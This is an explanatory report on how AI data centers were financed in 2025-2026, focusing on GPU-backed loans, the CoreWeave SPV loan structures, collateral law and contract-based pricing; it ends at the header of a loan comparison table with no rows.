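# Structured financing and GPU-backed loans for AI data centers in 2026

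## Why AI companies borrow to build data centers

Structured financing is borrowing tied to particular assets and contracts, which lenders rely on for repayment more than they rely on the company's business as a whole. In 2025 and 2026, cloud companies and specialist computing firms used it to pay for a large part of the data centers that train and run AI models. A newer form is the GPU-backed loan, in which the lender takes a claim on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and usually on the contracts under which customers rent them. Other lenders fund the building, the power supply or the borrowing company itself, and one project can have several of these debts at once.

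The construction that this borrowing finances is large even compared with past building booms. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that American investment in data centers, their power and their computers will equal about 2.8 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032 if developers build everything they have announced or planned. Railroad construction equaled about 2.4 percent a year between 1865 and 1890, and investment in the telecom boom around 2000 equaled 0.8 percent.

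### What the money buys

A data center consists of land, a building, a power supply, cooling equipment, and computers. In *How data center financing rewrites the rulebook*, the law firm A&O Shearman calls the building the "shell" and the expensive equipment inside it the "core". In a "powered shell", the landlord provides the building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers.

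AI has raised the amount of power that each part of the building must deliver. A rack, or cabinet, of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and moving air could cool it. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. About two thousand such racks make up a campus of 200 megawatts (MW), which uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. Because power sets the limit on how much computing a site can hold, the industry quotes costs per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down the cost of a 200 MW campus for training AI models like this:

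| Part | Cost | Cost per MW | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center building, with its internal power and cooling | $2.2 billion | $11 million | 27% |
| Substations, transmission and grid connection | $0.4 billion | $2 million | 5% |
| Servers, GPUs, networking and storage | $5.6 billion | $28 million | 68% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 million | 100% |

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), gives lower estimates of $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell and $21 million to $31 million with GPUs and servers installed. The two sources' estimates are fairly close for the building but differ for the computers, for which Cleary Gottlieb's ranges imply roughly $13 million to $17 million per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that GPUs for training fill 70 percent of the campus at $40 million per megawatt, and a site with fewer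 or cheaper chips would cost much less. In both estimates, the computers account for at least half the total cost.

These parts also wear out at different speeds. Mitsubishi HC Capital America, in *Financing the Physical Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, warns other lenders against treating AI infrastructure as a single kind of asset, because the building may hold its value for decades while power and cooling systems often last 10 to 15 years. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of a GPU at around seven years and notes that some believe it could be as short as three. A twenty-year loan may suit the building, but the first set of chips would wear out before it was repaid, and probably the second and third too. This is one reason borrowers often finance the building and the chips separately. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, lenders have typically wanted loans against chips fully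 repaid within three to five years.

Data centers also require spending long before they bring in revenue. Cleary Gottlieb reports that projects built in 2022 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operations, up from less than three years in 2008. The firm regards power, not capital, as the main constraint on new data centers. But the wait for power also affects financing, because borrowers have to pay interest before they collect any rent.

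### The companies involved

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta and, on most lists, Oracle. They build data centers for their own products and, apart from Meta, sell a wide range of computing services to others. All five have investment-grade credit ratings and large businesses besides AI.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, mainly rent out GPU computing. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they are leaner than the hyperscalers and can offer similar GPU capacity for less. Some of their biggest customers, including Meta, are much larger companies. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports more than 190 operators, most of them young and funded by venture capital.

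AI model developers often create the demand for data centers but do not guarantee the debt that finances them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, as Van Nieuwerburgh observes, and could not support borrowing on this scale alone. They get much of their computing through hyperscalers, whose credit satisfies the lenders.

A sponsor is the company or fund that sets up a project, puts in the equity (the owners' money, which takes the first losses) and arranges the borrowing. Sponsors include property developers, infrastructure funds and former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which already had sites with power. A hyperscaler can be a sponsor or just the tenant.

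### Basic terms of credit

Secured debt is backed by collateral, which the lender may take and sell if the borrower stops paying. Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds are unsecured, so lenders rely on the company's general ability to pay. J.P. Morgan makes a related distinction between corporate debt, which a company can raise quickly and spend as it likes, and project-level debt, which is tied to a single project.

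The interest rate on a loan is a reference rate plus a spread. For most loans in this market the reference rate is SOFR, the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds, and lenders measure the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Fixed-rate bonds usually use the yield on US Treasury bonds instead. In June 2026 the developer Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of secured notes for a data center in Texas at 165 basis points over Treasuries, or about $70 million a year more than the US government would pay to borrow the same amount. J.P. Morgan, which led the sale, says no data center construction bond had ever had a narrower spread. The notes covered 95 percent of the project's cost, and a tenant with a high investment-grade rating had already leased the whole building for 15 years.

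A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The lowest investment-grade ratings are Baa3 from Moody's and BBB- from S&P. Many insurers can hold only small amounts of debt rated lower than this, so investment-grade debt has far more potential buyers. Agencies pay close attention to leverage, which is a company's debt relative to its earnings or assets.

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that a sponsor creates to hold one set of assets and the related debts. Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom* explains that the lender looks more at the project's expected cash flow than at the sponsor's balance sheet. Recourse is the lender's right to claim against the sponsor as well as the SPV. If the project fails and the loan has little or no recourse, the sponsor loses the equity it put in but keeps the rest of its business. If the sponsor does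 not control the SPV under accounting rules, it can leave the SPV's debt off its own balance sheet.

### Whether the hyperscalers ran out of cash

Company accounts for the third quarter of 2026 support the claim that some of the five biggest technology companies can no longer pay for AI out of their own earnings. This is a common explanation for their turn to debt, and Ehsan (2026) made the claim about all five at the end of October in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*.

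*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes as nearly three times the level of two years before.

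A company's need to borrow depends on its free cash flow, which is the cash its operations bring in minus its capital spending. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collects the figures for five technology giants and reports that three had negative free cash flow.

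| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | –$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | –$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | –$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Together, the four companies' capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations by about $26 billion. This sum is approximate because the companies do not all define free cash flow and capital spending the same way. Their operations still paid for well over four-fifths of the $210 billion they spent. Amazon's shortfall alone was larger than the combined shortfall. Meta came close to breaking even, with about $32.8 billion from operations against $34.9 billion of capital spending.

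Some of the quarter's figures have little to do with AI construction. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and was building up stocks of its own AI chips for sale. Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion but spent about $45 billion because outside firms delivered computing capacity late, which made its figures look better than they otherwise would have.

The fall in free cash flow is clearer than its current level. Meta had positive free cash flow of $10.6 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion over twelve months to negative $42.4 billion over the next twelve, and the company expects to spend considerably more in 2027. 王 also reports an S&P forecast that six large companies (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) will have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and recover only by 2029.

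Capital spending also leaves out much of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay. When a company agrees to rent a data center that someone else is building, the builder bears the construction cost and the tenant pays rent over the following years. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Moody's found hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. If they had built all that capacity themselves, their cash would have run short sooner and by more. So it is fair to say that most of them could not fund the present pace of building from operations alone, though they could build more slowly or borrow in their own names.

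Quinn Emanuel's March 2026 memo *AI Data Center Financing and Litigation Risks* compares roughly $60 billion of AI revenue in 2025 with roughly $400 billion of capital spending, which makes the shortfall look much wider. The comparison helps in judging whether the investment will pay off, but it is a poor measure of the need to borrow, because the companies also earn cash from advertising, retail and software, and because a server bought in 2025 earns its revenue in later years.

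### The $1.5 trillion gap

The most widely cited estimate of the need for outside money comes from Morgan Stanley. The bank expected the world to spend about $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, including hardware, buildings and power. It estimated that hyperscalers could pay for about half of that from their own cash flow, leaving a "financing gap" of $1.5 trillion that outside investors would have to supply.

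Of that sum, the bank expected about $800 billion to come from private credit, meaning loans by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Corporate debt would supply about $200 billion and structured finance, such as asset-backed securities, about $150 billion. The remaining $350 billion or so would come from other sources, including private equity. Debt would make up only about 40 percent of the full $2.9 trillion, but Van Nieuwerburgh points out that it is spread unevenly. The hyperscalers put much of their own money into servers, while outside lenders concentrate on buildings and power, where debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost.

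The estimate is also old. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* dates it to July 2025, and spending has since exceeded most forecasts. Cleary Gottlieb repeated it in September 2026, alongside a Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would spend more than $525 billion in 2026. Four companies had almost reached that amount by the end of September. The industry expects those four to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. If they do, their spending over the two years will be about 70 percent of what Morgan Stanley forecast for the whole world over four years, although some of it is not for data centers. Their income has also risen, with third-quarter cloud revenue growing 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google. The $1.5 trillion figure is not a current measurement of the gap, which is probably larger today.

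### Why each kind of company borrows

Neoclouds borrow because they do not have the cash to build their projects without loans. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a neocloud that rents a 200 MW building still needs $5.6 billion for the equipment, and it has no advertising or software business to help fund it. It can sell shares, but selling too many would leave its founders and early investors owning little of the company. It does have signed customer contracts, and Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes how operators usually borrow against the rent that the chips will earn.

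Hyperscalers have other ways to pay for data centers, but they use special-purpose vehicles to protect their credit ratings, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Financing off the balance sheet lets them build without raising the leverage ratios on which their ratings depend. Quinn Emanuel estimated in March that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets in under two years.

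Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana is good evidence that a need for cash was not the only reason to borrow. In October 2025, a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion of debt for the project. Meta had generated $10.6 billion of free cash flow in the previous quarter, and its debt was modest, at about 25 percent of the book value of its equity. The venture's debt yielded 6.58 percent, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates was at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. He estimates that the extra interest will total more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta bears through higher rent. He thinks Meta accepted that cost to protect its share price even more than its credit rating, since investors value it as a fast-growing software company and might pay less for an owner of heavy infrastructure.

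How well this protects a credit rating depends on whether the rating agencies count the hidden obligations, and they have begun to. Moody's has added up the unrecorded leases, and S&P has said it is watching debt-like contractual commitments, among other things. If the agencies come to treat such leases as debt, a hyperscaler would still pay the higher rate, but its rating would get less protection.

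Hyperscalers also borrow this way to spread risk. If demand for AI computing disappoints, a company that rents some of its data centers on short leases can leave part of the loss with landlords and their lenders instead of bearing all of it. The amount of risk transferred depends on the guarantees the tenant gives in return, and Van Nieuwerburgh stresses that moving risk to other investors does not reduce it. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for protecting credit ratings, because it rests mostly on deal terms that also keep debt off the balance sheet.

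AI companies also use different financing structures to reach different investors, because each investor limits how much debt it will hold from the same few companies. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast quoted by Cleary Gottlieb, expects these limits to become somewhat more binding in the coming years. *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role* (Coulton, Messina and colleagues, 2026) mentions insurers that will buy very long-term debt and sponsors that may want equity with some protection against loss. Reaching more investors became more important in the autumn of 2026. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that interest rates were rising then while investors grew more skeptical.

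### Risks that the lawyers list

Lawyers who work on these deals have described what could go wrong for lenders and sponsors. Cleary Gottlieb's memo of September 9, 2026, covers the risks mainly from the point of view of people structuring new financings. Quinn Emanuel, a litigation firm, focused its March memo on the lawsuits that might follow a failure. That memo was circulating again in October, according to *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing* (Hoffman, 2026). Most of the risks below come from Cleary Gottlieb, and the last three come from Quinn Emanuel.

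- The only tenant stops paying or ends its lease early, and the owner cannot easily find another for a building made to order.
- The tenant is a neocloud without an investment-grade rating, so the loan depends on a stronger company's guarantee or on what the building could earn from someone else.
- Power arrives years late, or costs more than planned.
- Construction runs late, which may let the tenant cancel and may mean that a guarantee tied to the lease never takes effect.
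- The GPUs become outdated before the borrower has repaid the debts that depend on them.
- Demand for AI computing falls short of what the builders expected.
- Borrowers cannot replace old debt with new debt when it falls due.
- Regulators or local residents block the site. New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year from July 14, 2026.
- One default sets off others among companies that are tied together by debts and contracts.
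- A guarantee or other credit support fails to pay out when the lenders need it.
- Investors sue over debts that companies kept off their balance sheets, or over ratings that proved too high.

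## How a loan secured on GPUs is put together

In a typical GPU-backed loan, a neocloud sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) and transfers a customer contract to it, along with the servers needed to fulfill the contract. Lenders pay for most of the servers in stages as the SPV buys them. The customer's payments go into bank accounts that the lenders oversee, and the parent company receives only what remains after the SPV has paid its debts. If the SPV stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the servers, the contract, the cash and the SPV itself.

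### From mining machines to CoreWeave

Lenders were financing specialized computers before the AI boom. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a newsletter's history of the market, reports that the investment firm Upper90 had been making equipment-backed loans to Crusoe, then a cryptocurrency miner, since 2019. Other lenders made smaller loans against mining hardware. CoreWeave also began as a miner, of Ethereum. Mining machines have no customers, so lenders depended on the price of the coins mined and on the machines' resale value.

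In August 2023, CoreWeave announced a far larger loan of $2.3 billion, mainly to buy computing equipment for its customers (CoreWeave, 2023). The hedge fund Magnetar and the investment firm Blackstone led the lending, and funds run by BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle joined them. Data Gravity estimates that the money went toward more than $3 billion of servers, containing 70,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It argues that this loan was the first to put the chips and the customer contracts into one SPV, and that every later GPU loan descends from it.

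The loan was a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), meaning the lenders agreed to the full amount at the start and paid it out in stages. CoreWeave numbers its DDTLs and calls this one DDTL 1.0.

In May 2024, Blackstone and Magnetar led a second loan, DDTL 2.0, of up to $7.5 billion, more than three times the size of the first. The borrower was a new SPV. The money was for carrying out contracts that CoreWeave had already signed, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024), a notice from CoreWeave's lawyers. CoreWeave has published the credit agreement, including changes up to September 2025, and most of the terms below come from it.

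### Moving the contract and servers into the SPV

The two borrowers, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II and Co. IV, are Delaware limited liability companies. A new company of this kind has no old debts or unrelated business whose creditors could compete with the lenders. It also has no customers until its parent supplies them.

Customers may sign with the parent, which then has to assign the contract (transfer its rights and duties) to the SPV. CoreWeave filed one customer agreement with its stock market prospectus, and Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* (2025), an index of those documents, shows that the parent, CoreWeave, Inc., signed it.

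CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), which contains the full terms of the 2024 loan, also allows the SPV to use the loan to buy servers from its parent. The lenders see each invoice, and the price may not exceed the amount they have agreed to fund for those servers. Otherwise the parent could sell the servers to the SPV at a markup and take the difference out of the loan.

The SPV owns the servers but depends on its parent to keep them running. In the 2023 loan, CoreWeave's *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023) includes the parent's data center leases and an intercompany services agreement among the project's important contracts. If the parent failed, the SPV could still own working servers and a valuable contract but have nobody to operate the servers and possibly no data center lease in its own name.

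All these contracts have to be acceptable to the lenders before anyone signs them. Clifford Chance applies this to the manufacturer's contract, the data center agreement and the customer's lease, and describes banks proposing changes while the other parties are still negotiating. A customer contract that forbids assignment, for example, is hard to change after the servers have arrived.

### Paying out the money

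The lenders in the 2024 loan do not hand over $7.5 billion on the first day. CoreWeave's SPV sends a request each time it needs money, and it has to meet a set of conditions before they pay. The main ones are:

- The lenders have received the customer contracts and found them satisfactory.
- The amount requested is no more than the agreed funding for the servers in question.
- Expected contract income is at least 1.4 times a measure of the debt, tested separately for customers with and without investment-grade ratings.
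- The sellers have confirmed payment and released any claims on the servers, or will do so as soon as the loan money reaches them.
- The SPV is not in default and holds a required minimum of cash.
- If the money is for a customer without an investment-grade rating, that customer has not failed to accept its GPUs.

Within 60 days of each payment, the SPV must give the lenders the serial numbers of the servers it bought, or the rack serial numbers if it does not have the server ones. This lets the lenders tell their collateral apart from identical machines in the same hall.

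Paying out the loan in stages limits the lenders' losses if a project goes wrong early. The borrower benefits too, because it pays full interest only on money it has drawn. CoreWeave pays 0.5 percent a year on the undrawn part of DDTL 4.0, its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors.

Lenders still face the risk that a customer rejects the equipment, even though the loan is paid out in stages. The 2024 loan lets the SPV buy servers before the customer accepts them and requires it to make commercially reasonable efforts to get them accepted promptly. A refusal can stop further loan payments for that customer, but by then the lenders have already paid for some of the machines. Lenders are most exposed between delivery and acceptance, when the servers may not yet be earning revenue.

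### Where the customers' payments go

Once the servers are working, the SPV bills the customer and has the payments sent to an account at U.S. Bank. The bank pays the money out in a fixed order, which lenders call a waterfall. In the 2024 loan, CoreWeave's SPV must use it for:

1. Fees and expenses due under the loan documents, including those of the banks that administer the loan
2. Interest, every quarter
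3. Scheduled repayments of principal, every quarter
4. Operating costs, but only under contracts that the parent has transferred to the SPV
5. A reserve account, which receives everything left over

The parent can take money from the reserve only around the quarterly payment dates, and only if the SPV meets further conditions. Until then, the reserve can cover missed payments to the lenders. A calculation agent must countersign every withdrawal, so the SPV cannot move the money alone.

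This order is stricter for the borrower than in many project loans, where operating costs come first because a plant that cannot pay its bills will soon stop earning. Here the SPV may pay operating costs during the quarter, but it must keep enough in the account for the next payment of interest and principal.

Suppose an SPV collects $100 million in a quarter. It owes $1 million in fees, $20 million in interest, $50 million in principal and $10 million in operating costs, which leaves $19 million for the reserve. If the customer withholds $30 million the next quarter, the SPV can pay the fees and interest but is $1 million short on the principal. It takes that $1 million from the reserve, which is there to cover debts to the lenders. Nothing is left for operating costs, so the parent would probably have to pay the $10 million to keep the servers running.

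A GPU operator's customers can have a legal right to withhold part of their payment if the service falls below the agreed standard. Clifford Chance points out that ordinary lending against unpaid invoices involves goods the seller has already delivered, while a GPU operator must keep providing a service. The firm says lenders respond by monitoring performance in real time and including triggers that let them stop funding or demand earlier repayment.

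CoreWeave's September 2025 amendment added loans to the same SPV for further contracts and gave them a separate set of accounts. The SPV must use any money left over in one set to cover shortfalls in fees, interest or principal on the other group's loans before the parent can have it. Each group of lenders gains a second source of repayment, but a bad contract in one group can now use up the other's spare cash.

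### The collateral, item by item

The lenders take claims on almost everything the SPV owns and on the SPV itself. A collateral agent (U.S. Bank Trust Company in the 2023 and 2024 loans) holds these claims for all the lenders.

| Collateral | What it gives the lenders | How they establish the claim under US law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU servers | Machines that they can sell, or have another company run | Public filing; a landlord's agreement for access |
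| Rights under the customer contract | The payments that are supposed to repay the loan | Public filing; the customer's consent if they want to take over the contract |
| Bank accounts | Cash already collected, and the power to stop withdrawals | An agreement with the bank that gives them control |
| Ownership interests in the SPV | The whole company in one step, with its servers and contracts in place | Certificates, where they exist, with signed but undated transfer forms |
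| Insurance | A payout if the servers are damaged or destroyed | Naming the collateral agent as first to be paid |

The customer contract is worth the most while the customer keeps paying. Clifford Chance calls security over the hardware a "belt and braces" approach that suits the early stages of the market. But if the customer stops paying, the hardware may be nearly all the lenders have left, and its value will depend on how many other owners are selling at the same time.

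Being able to take over the SPV's ownership interests helps lenders keep the business running. A lender that seizes only the servers has to find a buyer, a building and probably a new customer. If it takes over the SPV instead, the servers stay where they are and the SPV keeps its customer contract. That contract may still let the customer leave when the SPV changes hands, so lenders have to check for such a clause before they lend.

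Collateral is only useful to the lenders if it stays in the SPV, so the CoreWeave agreement bars the SPV from taking on most other debt or giving other creditors claims on its property. The SPV needs the lead lenders' consent to transfer servers or important contracts to its parent or sister companies. For customer contracts longer than three years, it must also extend the manufacturer's warranty on newer servers to match, unless the extra cover would cost more than 2 percent of the servers' price.

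### Making the claim hold against other creditors

A lender's claim on collateral is called a security interest. In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in some version, governs most such claims on property other than land and buildings. It has separate rules for creating a claim and for protecting it against third parties.

The borrower creates the claim by signing an agreement that describes the collateral. The claim takes effect once the lender has provided or promised money and the borrower has rights in the collateral. It then binds the borrower, but a bankruptcy trustee acting for the other creditors could usually set it aside.

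To protect the claim, the lender must "perfect" it. For servers and contract rights, this usually means filing a short public notice called a financing statement. The lender files in the state where the borrower is registered, so one filing in Delaware can cover servers in New Jersey and Texas. Other lenders search the register before they lend, so they can see the claim there.

If two lenders have filed against the same property, the one that filed first usually has the first claim. There is an exception for whoever financed the purchase of a particular machine. For example, a supplier that sold servers on credit can move ahead of an earlier lender if it files within 20 days of delivery. The 2024 loan therefore requires sellers to release their claims when they receive the loan money.

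For bank accounts, the lender needs control instead of a filing. It usually gets control through a contract in which the bank agrees to follow the lender's instructions. CoreWeave must arrange such contracts for most of the SPV's accounts. The loan agreement exempts the main account for customer payments, but U.S. Bank, which pays out the money in that account, is a party to the loan.

#### The customer's consent

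Article 9 makes it easier for lenders to claim a customer's payments than to take over the customer's contract. It overrides most clauses that forbid a company to use money owed to it as collateral, so a lender can often collect from the customer even if the customer never agreed to the loan.

But the customer has no legal duty to accept a different operator and can usually still withhold money for poor service. Lenders therefore want a signed consent in which the customer typically agrees to pay into the chosen account, warn the lenders before cancelling, and give them time to fix the problem or bring in a replacement. Clifford Chance lists assignment, "step in rights" and the ability to replace a failing party among the points that lenders should check.

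#### Access to someone else's building

Many of the servers are in data centers that the SPV does not own. An unpaid landlord might lock the doors or claim the equipment inside. The landlord's lender might also want to take over the building.

A collateral access agreement deals with this in advance. The landlord typically recognizes the lenders' claim on the servers, gives up or postpones its own, and lets the lenders in for a set period to run or remove the machines. CoreWeave's SPV has 120 days after signing a data center lease to deliver such an agreement. For leases that existed when the loan was first funded, it only had to use its best efforts to deliver one within the same period. The lenders could therefore have money out for four months, and perhaps longer, without a landlord's promise of access.

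Access becomes harder to arrange when different lenders finance the building and the equipment. A&O Shearman warns that the lenders' interests often conflict, and that they have to negotiate who ranks first and who may step in. After a default, a GPU lender may want to keep the servers running where they are, while the building's lender may prefer to clear the space for a paying tenant. According to Clifford Chance, some sites also have several borrowers, which makes it more important to record accurately who owns each machine.

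### Keeping the SPV out of its parent's bankruptcy

Lenders want the SPV to keep operating even if its parent goes bankrupt. But a court could bring the servers into the parent's bankruptcy case by deciding that the parent still owns them because it never truly sold them to the SPV. The court could also merge the two companies' assets and debts, a rare step called substantive consolidation, if they had operated as a single business.

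The rules in the 2024 credit agreement make both outcomes less likely. CoreWeave's SPV must keep its own accounts and records, send its own invoices and do business in its own name. It may not mix its money with its parent's or take responsibility for another company's debts. Its dealings with the rest of the group must generally be on terms that unrelated companies would agree to.

The special-purpose vehicle (SPV) must also have at least one independent manager, whom the lenders approve. An SPV of this kind normally cannot file for bankruptcy without that manager's vote. This stops the parent from putting a healthy SPV into bankruptcy just to help the rest of the group.

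Lawyers describe such a company as "bankruptcy remote", but its parent can still be liable for its debts, as CoreWeave was in its first two loans. In 2023, CoreWeave guaranteed the SPV's debt unconditionally. The lenders could demand payment from CoreWeave as soon as the SPV missed a payment, without first selling any chips. The amount was limited only by the maximum that bankruptcy and fraudulent-transfer law would allow. CoreWeave also agreed to restrict its own borrowing, with a $375 million cap on much of its other debt until it had signed enough new customer contracts.

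CoreWeave gave a second guarantee on May 16, 2024, the date of the $7.5 billion loan. Because of these guarantees, the SPVs did little to protect CoreWeave from the lenders, although they did protect the lenders from its other creditors. Data Gravity attributes lenders' willingness to accept a young company as a borrower in 2023 to the contracts and the SPV. The guarantee must have helped as well, although it was worth least if CoreWeave as a whole failed, which was the outcome lenders feared most.

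By March 2026, lenders were willing to give up most of this protection if the customer contract was strong enough. CoreWeave guaranteed the DDTL 4.0 debt only for specified "bad acts", which in this kind of lending usually include fraud, misuse of the SPV's money and pushing the SPV into bankruptcy. The lenders have claims on substantially all of the SPV's assets and on all of the ownership interests in it, but they generally cannot turn to CoreWeave if the customer simply stops paying. They accepted these terms for a loan tied to a single contract with a hyperscaler, whose credit also determined much of the loan's price.

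### When the chips are in Germany

These methods do not automatically work abroad. The 2024 loan covers some foreign subsidiaries, and CoreWeave has to provide separate security documents and opinions from local lawyers for them.

Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* explains that German courts generally use the law of the place where a GPU is located to decide who owns it. For a server in Frankfurt, that is German law, even if the borrower is a Delaware company and New York law governs the loan agreement. In the United States, by contrast, the lender files where the borrower is registered.

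German law also has no general public register like the one under Article 9. A traditional pledge requires the borrower to hand over the property, which is impractical for servers that have to keep running. Lenders usually take a security transfer of ownership instead, in which the borrower transfers legal ownership to the lender but keeps and uses the machines until it repays the loan. The agreement must identify the machines precisely, so serial numbers and rack locations matter even more. Because no register shows who owns the machines, the lender also has to check whether the supplier has kept ownership until it receives full payment, as German sellers often do.

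A bankruptcy can bring in further rules, depending on where it takes place. German insolvency law generally applies if the failed company has its main center of business in Germany. If the company that sold the chips to the SPV goes bankrupt there, Bird & Bird considers it essential that the SPV can prove it owns them. Dutch law also determines ownership by where the chips are located, and a genuine sale to the SPV keeps them out of the seller's bankruptcy.

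Some newer loans try to avoid this paperwork with tokens, which are blockchain records that represent ownership of particular GPUs. The SPV gives the token to an online lending system as collateral and receives a loan in a digital currency. According to Bird & Bird, some American jurisdictions recognize such tokens as proof of title, but German and Dutch property law do not. A lender that holds only the token for a server in Frankfurt therefore cannot use it to prove that it owns the machine.

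## How the customer's contract sets the price and rating of the loan

At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave arranged a loan at 225 basis points over SOFR to buy servers for a customer with an investment-grade rating. Seven weeks later, it agreed to pay 450 basis points over SOFR on a loan to serve two customers without investment-grade ratings. The extra 225 basis points costs about $70 million a year on the full $3.1 billion of the second loan. CoreWeave used both loans to buy the same kind of equipment, so the difference in customers is probably the reason for the gap.

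### What lenders look for in a contract

A customer can rent GPUs by the hour and pay only for what it uses, or it can reserve a fixed amount of capacity for years and pay whether or not it uses it. The second arrangement is usually called take-or-pay, though Gilbert + Tobin calls it "pay-whether-used". Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour, and the operator owes $15 million a year on the loan that bought them. A take-or-pay contract brings in $21.9 million a year. If the customer paid only for use and kept the chips busy 60 percent of the time, the operator would collect $13.1 million, too little to cover its loan payments. According to Data Gravity, which cites CoreWeave's IPO prospectus, take-or-pay commitments covered 96 percent of the company's revenue.

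A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay for capacity it does not use, but not for capacity the operator fails to provide, so the protection is less complete than the name suggests. The operator usually promises a service level, such as the share of hours the servers will be available, and credits the customer's bill when it falls short. Long or repeated failures usually let the customer cancel.

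Small credits seldom endanger a loan, because lenders require contract income to exceed the loan payments. If income is 1.4 times the payments, credits would have to take more than a quarter of it before the rest no longer covered the payments. Cancellation is far more dangerous. Gilbert + Tobin says lenders can make further funding, or payments to the owner, depend on the contract revenue received or on the GPUs' average hourly uptime.

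If the customer can cancel without giving a reason, its take-or-pay promise can be nearly worthless, unless it must then pay a fee large enough to cover the remaining debt. The customer has most reason to cancel when market rents have fallen below the contract price, which is also when the operator would have the most trouble renting the chips to someone else. Lenders therefore check the contract for every event that lets the customer leave, including late delivery and the operator's bankruptcy.

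According to Gilbert + Tobin, lenders require operators to be able to end a contract if the customer breaks export-control law, and exclude customers based in or controlled from countries such as China and Russia. Customer contracts also typically bar a company from claiming force majeure (an event beyond its control) when the event is a trade restriction aimed at that company.

A customer can also weaken a contract by renegotiating it. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of seven CoreWeave loan agreements, describes a clause about this in DDTL 2.1, the loans that CoreWeave added to its 2024 borrowing in September 2025. If CoreWeave and a customer change one of the contracts behind those loans, the repayments cannot fall below the amounts set at signing unless the lenders agree, so any shortfall in what the customer pays would have to be covered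 from somewhere else.

The customer's payments can repay the whole loan only if the contract lasts until the loan matures. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes CoreWeave's delayed-draw loans before August 2026 as having contracts at least as long as the loans. With a shorter contract, lenders also have to judge what the chips could earn from the next customer.

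Many customers pay part of the price before service begins. Data Gravity reports that CoreWeave's customers prepay 15 to 25 percent of the contract value at signing, and it compares these prepayments to equity because they absorb losses before the lenders do. The practice seems to have grown. Cape Fear Advisors quotes CoreWeave's managers telling investors in November 2026 that customers had prepaid on 70 percent of that year's deals, some of them for the entire contract. The managers expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months.

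Prepayment helps lenders if the money goes toward the servers, because the loan can then be smaller. But a customer that prepays will pay less in the years when the loan falls due. If the parent company spent the prepayment on something else, the lenders could end up worse off than if the customer had paid monthly.

None of these terms protects the lender much if the customer cannot pay. Lenders look at the customer's credit rating and at whether the rated company signed the contract itself or a subsidiary signed without its guarantee.

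### Seven loans compared

Three of the loans in the table below went to borrowers other than CoreWeave. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, gives the terms of the neocloud Nebius's first secured loan. Lambda (2026) announced the terms of its August loan, and Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, describes Lambda's larger loan of October 1. Where the table lists two ratings, the first is from Moody's and the second is from Morningstar DBRS or, for DDTL 5.0, Fitch. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

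| Loan | Date | Size | Customers | Rating | Price | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
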